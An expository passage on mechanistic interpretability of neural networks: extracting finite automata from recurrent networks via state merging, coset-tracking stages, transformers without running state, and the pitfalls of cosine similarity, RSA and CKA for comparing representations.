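A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states, an output for each state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol. Van Rossem and Saxe build one from a recurrent network as follows.

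1. **States.** Run the network on a set of strings and record the hidden state $q_x$ after each string $x$. The hidden state before any input is the starting state.
2. **Transitions.** Apply the network's update $f$ to each state with each possible symbol $\sigma$, and record where it leads: $q_x \to f(q_x, \sigma)$.
3. **Outputs.** Apply the output layer to each state and record the answer.
4. **Merging.** Treat two states as one if the distance between them is below a small threshold, $\lVert q - q' \rVert < \varepsilon$.
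5. **Minimisation.** Use Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method from computer science, to combine any remaining states that no further input could tell apart.

Two identical hidden states remain identical after the network reads the same further symbols, so they can be treated as one state without error. If two states are only close, the gap between them may grow over later steps. Researchers therefore need to compare the automaton with the network on strings longer than those used to build the automaton.

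The number of states after merging shows how many situations the network distinguishes. Minimisation then reduces the automaton to the fewest states that give the same answers, so it cannot turn a tree of stored strings into a parity machine. If two states remain, the merged automaton was already computing parity for inputs of every length.

According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Giles and colleagues proposed in 1991 to group hidden states into clusters and use each cluster as a state of the automaton. However, the same symbol can send hidden states in one cluster to different clusters. The 2026 method chooses the most common transition and splits states to resolve these conflicts.

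Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used cosine similarity instead of distance. Their networks read strings of a's and b's and accepted or rejected each one according to a rule. The method starts with a tree of sample strings and merges two states if both accept or both reject, and if

$$\cos(h_1, h_2) > 1 - \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is usually 0.01. The threshold makes sense for a network whose units have all reached their extreme values of 1 or −1. With 100 such units, two states that differ in a single unit have a cosine of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 merges only identical states. Trained networks come close to these extremes without quite reaching them.

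Without the similarity condition, comparing current outputs is not enough to tell whether two strings lead to the same state. One of the rules accepts strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. It rejects both "a" and "b", but after another "a" it accepts the first string, now "aa", and still rejects the second, now "ba". An automaton that merged the states for "a" and "b" would give "aa" and "ba" the same answer, so it would get one of them wrong.

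Merrill and Tsilivis tested their method on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of such rules. Using 300 sample strings, they recovered the correct automaton every time for six of the languages and in three of five attempts for the seventh. For a rule that accepts only repetitions of "ab", a threshold of $\kappa = 0.5$ merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the automaton was correct but had many surplus states, and minimisation reduced it to two states. A strict threshold is therefore safer, because minimisation can remove surplus states but cannot undo a wrong merge. Cosine similarity also has more general faults, such as ignoring vector length.

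### From a tree to a parity machine

Van Rossem and Saxe trained their parity network on the strings of up to ten bits and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. They set $\varepsilon$ to 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states. At first the outputs were random, and the automaton had few states because the small initial weights put all the strings close together. It then grew into the complete tree.

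When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state. The error on longer strings then fell suddenly at all lengths, and the network was accurate on strings of up to 10,000 bits. The final automaton had far more than two states, but minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

With too little training data or larger initial weights, networks learned every training string but never merged their states. They kept a complete tree and scored 50% on strings of 100 bits, the same as guessing. With enough data and small enough initial weights, networks merged their states and scored 100%. The change was abrupt. The average distance between states never fell during training, which rules out the possibility that all the states had simply moved closer together under a fixed threshold.

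### Why states merge

States merge because the output layer is continuous, so nearby states produce similar outputs. Suppose 11 and 0110 should get the same answer, but the network is right only for 11. Moving the state for 0110 towards the state for 11 also moves the answer for 0110 towards the right one. Training makes small changes that reduce the error, so it can pull together states that should give the same answers. In van Rossem and Saxe's analysis, this happens without random noise or any penalty that favours simpler networks.

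They model two nearby states as points that training can move freely. The squared distance between them at the end of training is

$$\lVert h_2 - h_1 \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}A^2 + B^2}.$$

$B$ measures how much the target answers differ when the same symbols follow both strings. $A$ is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the amount of data and with how strongly the initial outputs respond to the gap between the states. The final distance is zero when $B = 0$ and $A < 0$. If any target answer differs, $B$ is positive and the states remain distinct.

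For a network with small initial weights, the condition for merging is roughly

$$y^*_{1,i} = y^*_{2,i} \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad C < N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

Here $y^*_{1,i}$ and $y^*_{2,i}$ are the target answers after the two strings and the same continuation $i$, $N$ is the number of continuations in the training data, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network. $G$ is the factor by which one update initially shrinks distances between states, $m$ is the length of the shorter string, and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. Two states merge if their strings have the same target answers from then on, the strings are long enough, there is enough data, and the initial weights are small enough.

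The shortest continuation in the parity data is no further symbols, so $n = 0$. Two strings of two bits have 511 possible continuations within the ten-bit limit, so if $G = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 511 × 10², or 51,100. Two strings of eight bits have only seven continuations, but the right-hand side is 7 × 10⁸, or 700 million. Longer strings therefore merge more easily. In the experiments, merging began only above a certain string length, which helps explain the surplus states in the final automaton.

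The formula does not explain why the network builds a tree first. A refined version of the model suggests that two states with matching answers can move at different speeds during training, so they may separate before they merge. The researchers saw this in the trained network, more often when the two strings had very different lengths.

They also checked all 103,460 pairs of states that had merged, and every pair agreed on all future answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because wrong merges were very unlikely once the network fitted the training data. Two strings with the same parity will agree after any continuation, and a network that answers correctly for two strings with different parities can hardly have almost identical states for them. The fact that states merged at all is more informative, since the tree was already giving the right answers. But the tree contains about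 a million pairs of strings with the same parity, so most of these pairs did not merge.

Parity is also an unusually simple task. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the experiments on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states, where two strings can give the same answer at first but different answers after the same symbols are added to both.

### When merging goes too far for the task

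A network may also treat inputs alike when the task requires it to distinguish them. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found that this can be a stage on the way to the full solution. Their networks had to track rearrangements of several objects, as in the group word problems described earlier.

One task used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. A network that tracks only the positions of two of the objects can distinguish 5 × 4 = 20 cases, each containing three of the 60 rearrangements. If it identifies the right case and picks one of the three at random, it is correct a third of the time.

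Such a group is a *coset*. In general, if $H$ is a set of rearrangements that is closed under combination and reversal, the coset of an arrangement $q$ is

$$Hq = \{hq : h \in H\}.$$

In the example, $H$ contains the three even rearrangements that leave both tracked objects in place. The network can update the coset without the full arrangement, because a new rearrangement $x$ takes $Hq$ to $H(qx)$. The two objects' current positions and the next rearrangement are enough to determine their new positions.

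Zhang and Li trained three gated recurrent units and three long short-term memory networks, a related recurrent design, on this task. All six went through a stage of about 33% accuracy, when most of their wrong answers came from the correct group of three. They then learned to track the full arrangement almost perfectly, although one later lost this ability.

On the harder task with all 120 rearrangements of five objects, three gated recurrent units moved through increasingly detailed versions of the problem.

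| What the network tracks | Number of cosets | Arrangements in each | Accuracy when guessing within the coset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the number of swaps is odd or even | 2 | 60 | 1.7% |
| Odd or even, and the place of one object | 10 | 12 | 8.3% |
| Odd or even, and the places of two objects | 40 | 3 | 33.3% |
| The full arrangement | 120 | 1 | 100% |

Two of the networks reached the last row, and the third stopped at 33%. The long short-term memory networks went through different stages, so the stages have no fixed order.

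To test whether the networks used the cosets, Zhang and Li returned to the 60-arrangement task and swapped a small part of the hidden state between runs (three dimensions in four networks and seven in the other two). Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions followed the donor run's coset, correctly updated by the recipient's inputs. The networks were therefore solving part of the problem step by step, even though two-thirds of their answers were wrong.

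An extracted automaton with too few states can therefore reflect either a partial procedure or a threshold that is too loose. Comparing the automaton's answers with the network's helps distinguish these cases. A network that tracks only cosets confuses the same inputs as the automaton, whereas if the threshold is too loose, the network gives right answers where the automaton gives wrong ones. The hidden states also varied within each coset, so a strict distance threshold could miss the grouping entirely.

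A network can also be partly accurate by using a shortcut that keeps no running state. On a task using the 12 even rearrangements of four objects, a transformer identified the correct group of four arrangements 99.96% of the time but the exact arrangement only 24.98% of the time. The correct group depends on how often each rearrangement occurs in the input, not on their order, so counting them is enough to identify it. In similar experiments on seven tasks, shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed the transformers' predictions after the first few positions.

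Shuffling would disrupt a network that tracks the places of two objects, because their final places depend on the order of the moves. The network also cannot combine such records for two separate blocks of moves. If the first block takes an object from place 1 to place 4, the object's final place depends on where the second block moves an object from place 4, but the record for that block covers only the objects that started in the two tracked places. This kind of coset therefore suits a network that updates one step at a time. Zhang and Li found it in recurrent networks but not in standard transformers, though they do not claim that transformers cannot learn it.

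### Transformers may have no running state

The merging test assumes that a network's current hidden state contains all the information it retains about earlier inputs. This is true of a basic recurrent network but not of a transformer, which can attend to every earlier position and so can recompute the answer at each step without keeping a running total.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) demonstrated this with a counting task in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. The network receives between 1 and 20 tokens of one kind, then a signal, and must then produce the same number of response tokens. When the two phases used different tokens, recurrent networks learned a count that goes up during the first phase and down during the second.

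The researchers then tested two-layer transformers by replacing the whole first-layer state at the latest position with one from another sequence. If that state held the running count, the transformer should have continued from the other sequence's count. Instead, it behaved as it had before the replacement in 96.4% of trials, and in 94.9% when irrelevant tokens meant that a token's position didn't reliably indicate the count.

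A transformer can update a running count only once per layer, so the two-layer transformers could not have kept one through all these steps. They could instead add up all the tokens at once, counting each token in the first phase as +1 and each response as −1.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) extends the argument to looped transformers. Looping adds depth, but if the network cannot combine state updates in parallel, each update must still happen in a later layer than the one before, so a fixed number of loops allows only a limited number of updates. Sending information from deep layers back to shallow layers at later positions avoids this limit. Zhang and Li found that one transformer with this kind of feedback passed through a coset stage, which they had otherwise seen only in recurrent networks.

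Different hidden states in an ordinary transformer are therefore not evidence of lookup. Matching states are also less informative than in a recurrent network. Two strings can produce identical vectors at the last position and still lead to different answers, because the next step also reads the vectors at earlier positions, which may differ. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) accordingly treats the transformer as a map from a whole string to a state, not as a rule for updating the previous state.

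Van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging in a one-layer transformer that learned subtraction modulo 96. They found no clear merging in its hidden states, but the number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the parity network. However, this count depended heavily on the threshold. With a much larger or smaller threshold, the patterns all counted as one or all counted as different.

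### Testing for merging from the answers alone

Researchers can avoid having to choose a hidden state by testing the model's behaviour instead. If two inputs should lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It compared different routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination.

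| Training routes | Valid next turns | Intersection readable by a linear probe | Same continuations after both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% |
| Shortest paths with varied travel costs | 100% | 92% | 5% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% |

The current intersection was thus readable in most cases, but the models often treated two routes to the same intersection differently. The test is strict, because a pair fails if even one continuation is acceptable after one route and not after the other. The researchers counted a turn as acceptable if the model gave it a probability above 1%, so a small difference near that threshold could make a pair fail.

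Despite their low scores, the models gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new combinations of start and destination, so they had not memorised whole journeys. They had learned something more general, but they did not treat every route to a place alike, which made some of them fragile. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with random valid ones, the share of valid journeys from the model trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. The model trained on random walks still completed 97% of journeys with half the turns replaced.

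## What cosine similarity, RSA and CKA leave out

Any test of whether two inputs lead to the same state depends on the similarity measure. Merrill and Tsilivis used cosine similarity, which compares two states. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare whole sets of states, such as a network's states on 1,000 problems at two different steps. All three can give high scores to states that lead to different answers and low scores to networks that perform the same function.

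### The three measures

The *cosine similarity* of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert} = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of matching entries add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) score 1. If a network kept a running total as the length of its hidden state, the cosine would not reflect changes in that total.

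*RSA* comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain activity with computational models. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, it starts from the distances between a system's own states. Researchers give both systems the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of states within each system, and correlate the two lists of distances:

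$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho\left(D^X_{ij},\, D^Y_{ij}\right), \quad i<j.$$

$D^X_{ij}$ is the distance between the states for inputs $i$ and $j$ in system $X$, and $\rho$ is usually a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. Suppose one network's states for inputs A, B and C are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). The distances are 1 for AB, 3 for AC and 3.16 for BC. A second network has a single unit with activations 0, 2 and 5, so its distances are 2 for AB, 5 for AC and 3 for BC. A and B are closest in both networks, but AC and BC swap ranks, so the rank correlation is 0.5.

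RSA ignores which units carry the information. *Representational geometry* points out that this spares researchers from having to match the units of one system to those of another. One of the two sets of distances that RSA compares can even come from an algorithm. For parity, an algorithm that keeps a running bit gives a distance of 0 between strings with the same parity and 1 between strings with different parity.

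*CKA* uses matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the linear version as

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take two networks with one unit each, whose activations on three inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 0, 0, 3. Subtracting the means leaves −1, 0, 1 and −1, −1, 2. The products add up to 3, so the top of the fraction is 9. The bottom is 2 × 6 = 12, and CKA is 0.75.

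CKA ignores rotation, overall scale and any shift that all the states share. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it to ignore rotation because two networks that start from different random weights can hold the same information in different directions. They did not want it to ignore every reversible linear change, such as stretching one direction more than another. A measure that ignored all such changes could not distinguish between networks whose states have at least as many independent directions as there are test inputs.

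### One large coordinate

The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. Without the first coordinate they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. If the last two coordinates hold the answer, the difference between the answers barely lowers the cosine of the full vectors.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that this happens in trained transformers. For GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, they calculated how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In two of XLNet's layers, a single coordinate contributed more than 99%. In XLNet's final layer, the largest contributor had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

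A large coordinate with the same value for every token would push all cosine similarities towards 1 but largely preserve their order. In the models Timkey and van Schijndel studied, the large coordinates also varied from token to token. When they removed one from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones, so different pairs of tokens now counted as similar. Yet setting the large coordinates to zero hardly changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2. This mismatch between the effect on cosines and the effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

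Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that newer models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, also have large coordinates. In the largest Qwen3 model they tested, two coordinates exceeded 1,000 at the first token, and one of these was also unusually large at most other tokens.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the most extreme values in the hidden states, which occur at only a few tokens. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the second layer adds these values and the 31st cancels them. The layers between typically change the coordinates that hold them by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than these values. A researcher comparing such a token's states across layers would therefore find them almost identical through most of the model, however its other coordinates changed.

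The likely cause is normalisation, which rescales the state to a standard size before each part of a layer uses it. One very large coordinate therefore shrinks all the others, and Qiu and colleagues argue that models use it to control the size of the others. After rescaling, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. For the large coordinates this weight can be as low as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1, so they contribute little directly.

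Extreme values still matter to training. Capping all values at 100 made training fail in one of Qiu and colleagues' standard models, although other designs could reduce the large values without hurting performance. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that extreme values also limit the training signal that builds up at tokens that receive a lot of attention, which is compatible with the other explanation.

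Researchers cannot rely on deleting a standard list of coordinates. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of the language model Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates were different in every version. The size of the extreme values depended strongly on weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights.

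One remedy is to centre the states by subtracting each coordinate's mean. Another is to standardise them, which also divides by the standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel judged these methods by how well the similarities matched human ratings of word similarity. Centring usually helped, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates varied too much. Standardising worked best overall. Their test concerned word meaning, so it doesn't show which method is best for detecting computation.

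However, standardising also gives a coordinate that contains only faint noise the same weight as one that holds the answer. Subtracting a separate mean at each step removes any movement that all problems share, such as a count of the steps so far, while subtracting one mean taken over all steps keeps it.

### Small updates to a large state

Each part of a transformer layer adds its output to the existing state. If the state is (10, 0) and the update is (0, 1), the new state is (10, 1), and its cosine with the old one is

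$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.995.$$

If the output layer answers 1 when the second coordinate is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, this small update alone determines the answer. After 100 updates of the same size, each perpendicular to the starting state and to all the others, the cosine similarity with the starting state would still be 0.71.

CKA has a related weakness because it gives the most weight to the directions in which states vary most. For example, if states have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the second holds the answer, deleting it still leaves a CKA of 0.99995 between the original and altered states. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment on real networks in which removing low-variance directions made probes much less accurate but hardly changed CKA.

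Researchers can compare the updates instead of the states. If the state goes from (10, 0) to (10, 1) and then to (11, 1), the last two states have a cosine similarity of 0.99996, but the two updates, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0. Comparing the updates shows that the network did something different at the second step.

However, updates don't show whether a change in the hidden state mattered. The looped model Sona made varied updates that often barely affected its output. Once a state has nearly settled, its updates may be mostly numerical noise. Extreme coordinates can also dominate an update at the layers that add or cancel them, so researchers may need to standardise the updates as well.

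### Rotation

A network could count modulo four by rotating its hidden state 90 degrees at each step, through (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Suppose researchers run it from all four starting states and compare the states at one step with those at the next. The distances between states stay the same, so RSA and CKA both equal 1, although each state has a cosine similarity of 0 with its successor. The table compares this with other ways the same four states could change.

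| Change to every state | Average cosine with next state | CKA between steps | Average relative update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Turns by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Doubles in length | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves by (10, 0) | 0.05 | 1 | 10 |

CKA ignores rotation, so it cannot distinguish a network that counts by rotating its hidden state from one that does nothing. Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing two separately trained networks, but the steps of a looped network share weights and an output layer, so a rotation that leaves CKA unchanged can change the answer.

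The cosine is more useful here, especially for states several steps apart. The counter's state has cosines of 0, −1, 0 and 1 with the states one, two, three and four steps later, which shows that it repeats every four steps. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares the rules by which states move rather than the shapes they form.

### One score for many inputs

Averaging cosine similarity across problems can hide a mixture of lookup and computation. Suppose a network recalls half its answers and computes the other half. By step 3, its hidden states have a cosine of 1 with their final states on the recalled problems and 0 on the computed ones. The average is 0.5, the same as for a network with a cosine of 0.5 on every problem. Plotting the cosine for each problem distinguishes the two networks.

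Telling recalled answers from computed ones is harder with CKA because it gives only one score for the whole set of problems. Consider six problems, each with a two-coordinate state. The network recalls the answers to two of them, and their states stay at (10, 0) and (−10, 0). It computes the answers to the other four. The first coordinates of their states stay at 0, while the second coordinates change from 1, 1, −1, −1 at one step to 1, −1, 1, −1 at the next. CKA between the two steps is 1 for the two recalled problems and 0 for the four computed ones, but 0.9996 for all six together. The recalled problems dominate the score because their states are much farther apart than the others.

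Something similar happens in real networks. According to Davari and colleagues, a few dominant inputs caused the very high CKA scores that earlier researchers had found between the later layers of large networks.

Researchers should therefore split the problems into groups before calculating CKA, for example by whether they appeared in training. This split may be imperfect, since a network can still compute the answer to a problem it saw in training. Smaller groups also raise the CKA score that unrelated states would get by chance.

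### Low scores for networks that do the same job

Some harmless differences lower the scores. Davari and colleagues proved that moving a single state far from the others can push CKA close to zero, even if the next layer ignores the direction of the move. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that RSA and CKA change when a network duplicates some of its features. For example, two networks might hold the same two unrelated quantities, which vary equally. If one network holds each quantity in one unit, and the other holds the first in nine identical units and the second in one, their CKA is only 0.78, although they contain the same information.

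Symmetry in the inputs can have the same effect, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*. In their simplest example, four neurons with preferred directions 90 degrees apart encode a direction on a circle. If the neurons prefer east, north, west and south, each of those directions activates one neuron, so the states for any two of them have a similarity of 0. If the preferred directions all turn by 45 degrees, east, north, west and south each activate two neurons, and the states for neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.5. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases.

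The difference shrinks when more neurons cover the circle. If each neuron still responds to half the circle, the similarity varies by 0.5 with four neurons but by only about 0.025 with 16. Adding neurons does not always help, though, because training sometimes left a network of 15 neurons with only four distinct preferred directions.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same problem in 1,000 small networks that learned to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of a handwritten character. The more two networks differed in their preferred rotations, the lower their CKA (correlation −0.91). But a network's preferred rotations had no clear relation to its reconstruction error (correlation 0.03), so a low CKA did not mean that one network reconstructed the character less accurately.

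The argument applies only when the task treats all rotations alike. If a network has to recognise upright characters, the position of its preferred rotations may matter. Arithmetic modulo 12 has a comparable symmetry, because adding 1 to one of the numbers also adds 1 to the answer. Comparisons between networks that learn it may therefore have the same problem. Researchers can correct for a symmetry only if they know about it, and their choice of inputs for the comparison can hide or exaggerate its effect.

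### Baselines and ceilings

A CKA of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical score for unrelated states. Two sets of independent random states, each with $d$ units and the same number of inputs $n$, have an expected CKA of roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 units, that is about 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and 0.91 for 100 inputs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate this baseline by shuffling. They keep one set of states fixed, randomly reassign the inputs in the other, and calculate the score again. After 200 shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed and rescale the original score $s$:

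$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

If the original score is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.60, the calibrated score is 0.25.

Searching for the best match also raises scores. Comparing every step of one 32-step run with every step of another gives 1,024 scores, and the best of them may be high by chance. To account for this, Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once and repeat the whole search.

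Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before calibration, which seemed to show that better language models resemble vision models more closely. Calibration reduced the correlation to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure that checks only whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both models.

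Shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. The states along one trajectory aren't interchangeable, so researchers should shuffle whole problems and keep each problem's steps together. They can instead correct the bias in the CKA formula, which takes less computation and is the subject of *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise or mismatching the inputs raised ordinary CKA but not a debiased version.

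A score above the shuffled baseline shows that two sets of states are related, but the relation may come from the inputs or the architecture rather than from training. Comparing the score with that of an untrained copy of the network helps to check this. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) passed random inputs through an untrained transformer layer and found that the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs. In the trained speech models they tested, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen states was at least 0.2 in every layer. The untrained copy needs the same inputs and the same number of steps as the trained network, because small effects can build up over many loops.

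Researchers also need to know the highest score a model could reasonably get. In brain studies, even a perfect model would not score 1, because measurements and behaviour vary between sessions. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* estimates this maximum by comparing the distances from each session with the average over the other sessions. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* does the same with participants instead of sessions, and adds an upper estimate by including the participant's own data in the average.

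A network without random elements gives the same states each time it receives the same input, but training varies, so separate training runs can take the place of participants. If runs of the same design score 0.80 with one another, a score of 0.75 with another design is almost as high as researchers could expect. Estimating this ceiling requires training several networks of each design. Architecture alone can affect the scores. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), CKA scores grouped networks by architecture on each of three tasks.

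The highest possible score in a comparison with an algorithm can also be below 1. For the four two-bit strings, the running bit predicts a distance of 0 for the two same-parity pairs and 1 for the other four pairs. Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation called Kendall's $\tau_A$ for predictions with ties like these. If a network places both same-parity pairs closer together than all the others, but its six distances all differ, it scores only 8/15, or about 0.53. A researcher who expected a score near 1 would wrongly reject the running bit as an explanation.

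Reporting several measures helps when they have different weaknesses, as cosine similarity and CKA do in the counting example. It also gives researchers more chances to pick a favourable result, so they should choose the measures in advance. Agreement between RSA and CKA adds little evidence if neither detects the relevant change. Even a perfect comparison of states could fail to show how a network gets from one state to the next.

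## Why similar states do not establish the same computation

Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden states, or different functions with the same hidden states. Suppose a network adds two numbers. Its first layer passes the inputs on unchanged, so the hidden state is $(x_1, x_2)$, and its second layer adds the two coordinates. Another network's first layer multiplies $x_2$ by 10, and its second layer divides it by 10 before adding. The two networks always give the same answer, but they arrange their states differently. For the inputs A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 1), the closest states are those for A and C in the first network and those for A and B in the second. RSA with a rank correlation gives the two networks a similarity score of only 0.5.

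Suppose a third network has the same first layer as the original, but its second layer subtracts where the original's adds. RSA and CKA both give these two networks a score of 1, although their answers differ whenever $x_2$ is not zero. This is because both methods compare only the hidden states, which the second layer does not affect.

### When similarity tracks function

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every solution with the lowest possible training error for a two-layer linear network and identifies four overlapping types. The network's output is $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$ and its hidden state is $h = W_1 x$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the two layers. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ can change the hidden states but never the output.

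| Type of solution | What it keeps as small as possible | Pattern of similarities between states |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing beyond the training error | Almost any |
| Least-squares | The overall map from input to output | Almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | The hidden states and the output weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | All the weights | Fixed by the training data |

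In the adding example, a minimum weight-norm solution keeps only a multiple of the sum. Its states lie along a line in order of their sums, and the line can point in any direction. General solutions are far less constrained. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had to place 16 items in a hierarchy, where a pea, for example, counted as a living thing, a plant and a vegetable. They found a general solution whose hidden states for these items formed the shape of an elephant.

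In another experiment, the networks' weights drifted in small random steps that left the output on the training data unchanged. For least-squares solutions, RSA scores rose and fell unpredictably, whether the two networks computed the same function or different ones. For the two minimum-norm types, the scores stayed constant, but a network of one type did not perfectly match a network of the other even when both computed the same function. RSA therefore shows whether two networks compute the same function only when both are under the same constraint and that constraint forces a unique pattern of similarities.

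A linear decoder trained on the states at the start of the drift soon failed, because states can rotate while the similarities between them stay fixed. A probe trained on one network may likewise fail on another that holds the same values, so researchers should train a new probe for each network.

Braun and colleagues proved that neither accuracy on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs forces a particular pattern of similarities between hidden states. Resistance to noise in the weights does force one, because only the minimum representation-norm solutions have the lowest expected error under such noise.

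### How far the linear result carries

The results show that two networks can have different hidden states and still compute the same function, which is also true of nonlinear networks. They do not compare lookup with an iterative procedure, because the two-layer linear networks in this analysis cannot compute parity and have no repeated steps.

Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until the hidden states for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. Simpler edits, such as adding hidden units that the output layer does not use, changed the pattern of similarities among hidden states but left every output the same.

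Before these deliberate alterations, ordinary training from small initial weights had produced a pattern that reflected the task. The experiments therefore show that RSA can mislead, but not how often it does so in unaltered networks. A looped network should also be harder to rearrange than these networks, because each loop takes the previous loop's result as its input, so any rearrangement has to work for both loops.

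The conclusion also depends on what "similar" means. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function, but under a stricter definition, in which similar states must preserve the information needed to reconstruct the input. In that proof, function means what can be worked out from the states. The adding and subtracting networks are alike by this standard, because both the sum and the difference can be worked out from either network's states. The proof doesn't establish which of the two a network calculates.

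### Easy features can hide hard ones

Even when similarity scores reflect something the networks compute, they may reflect only the simplest part. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that gave two yes-or-no answers about each input. One answer depended on a simple linear feature and the other on a highly nonlinear one. The network gave both answers correctly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the linear feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the states and the nonlinear one for only about 5%.

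This imbalance distorted RSA. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard feature. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features resembled networks trained on easy features more than they resembled one another. This weakens the case for using separate training runs to set a ceiling for similarity scores, since a network could reach that ceiling without being able to do the hard task.

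The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For instance, it can divide up the inputs in more than one way to determine whether exactly one of two bits is on, and the resulting states cannot be converted into one another without loss. Networks that reliably give the same answers can therefore have quite different states.

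An easy final answer could similarly hide faint intermediate results. CKA favours the directions with the most variance, so it could give two networks a similarity score close to 1 even if one holds the answer and a faint intermediate result while the other has recalled the answer and holds nothing else. Lampinen and colleagues measured features that the network had to output, so the imbalance they found may not apply to intermediate results, but a network has less need to represent those strongly once it has used them.

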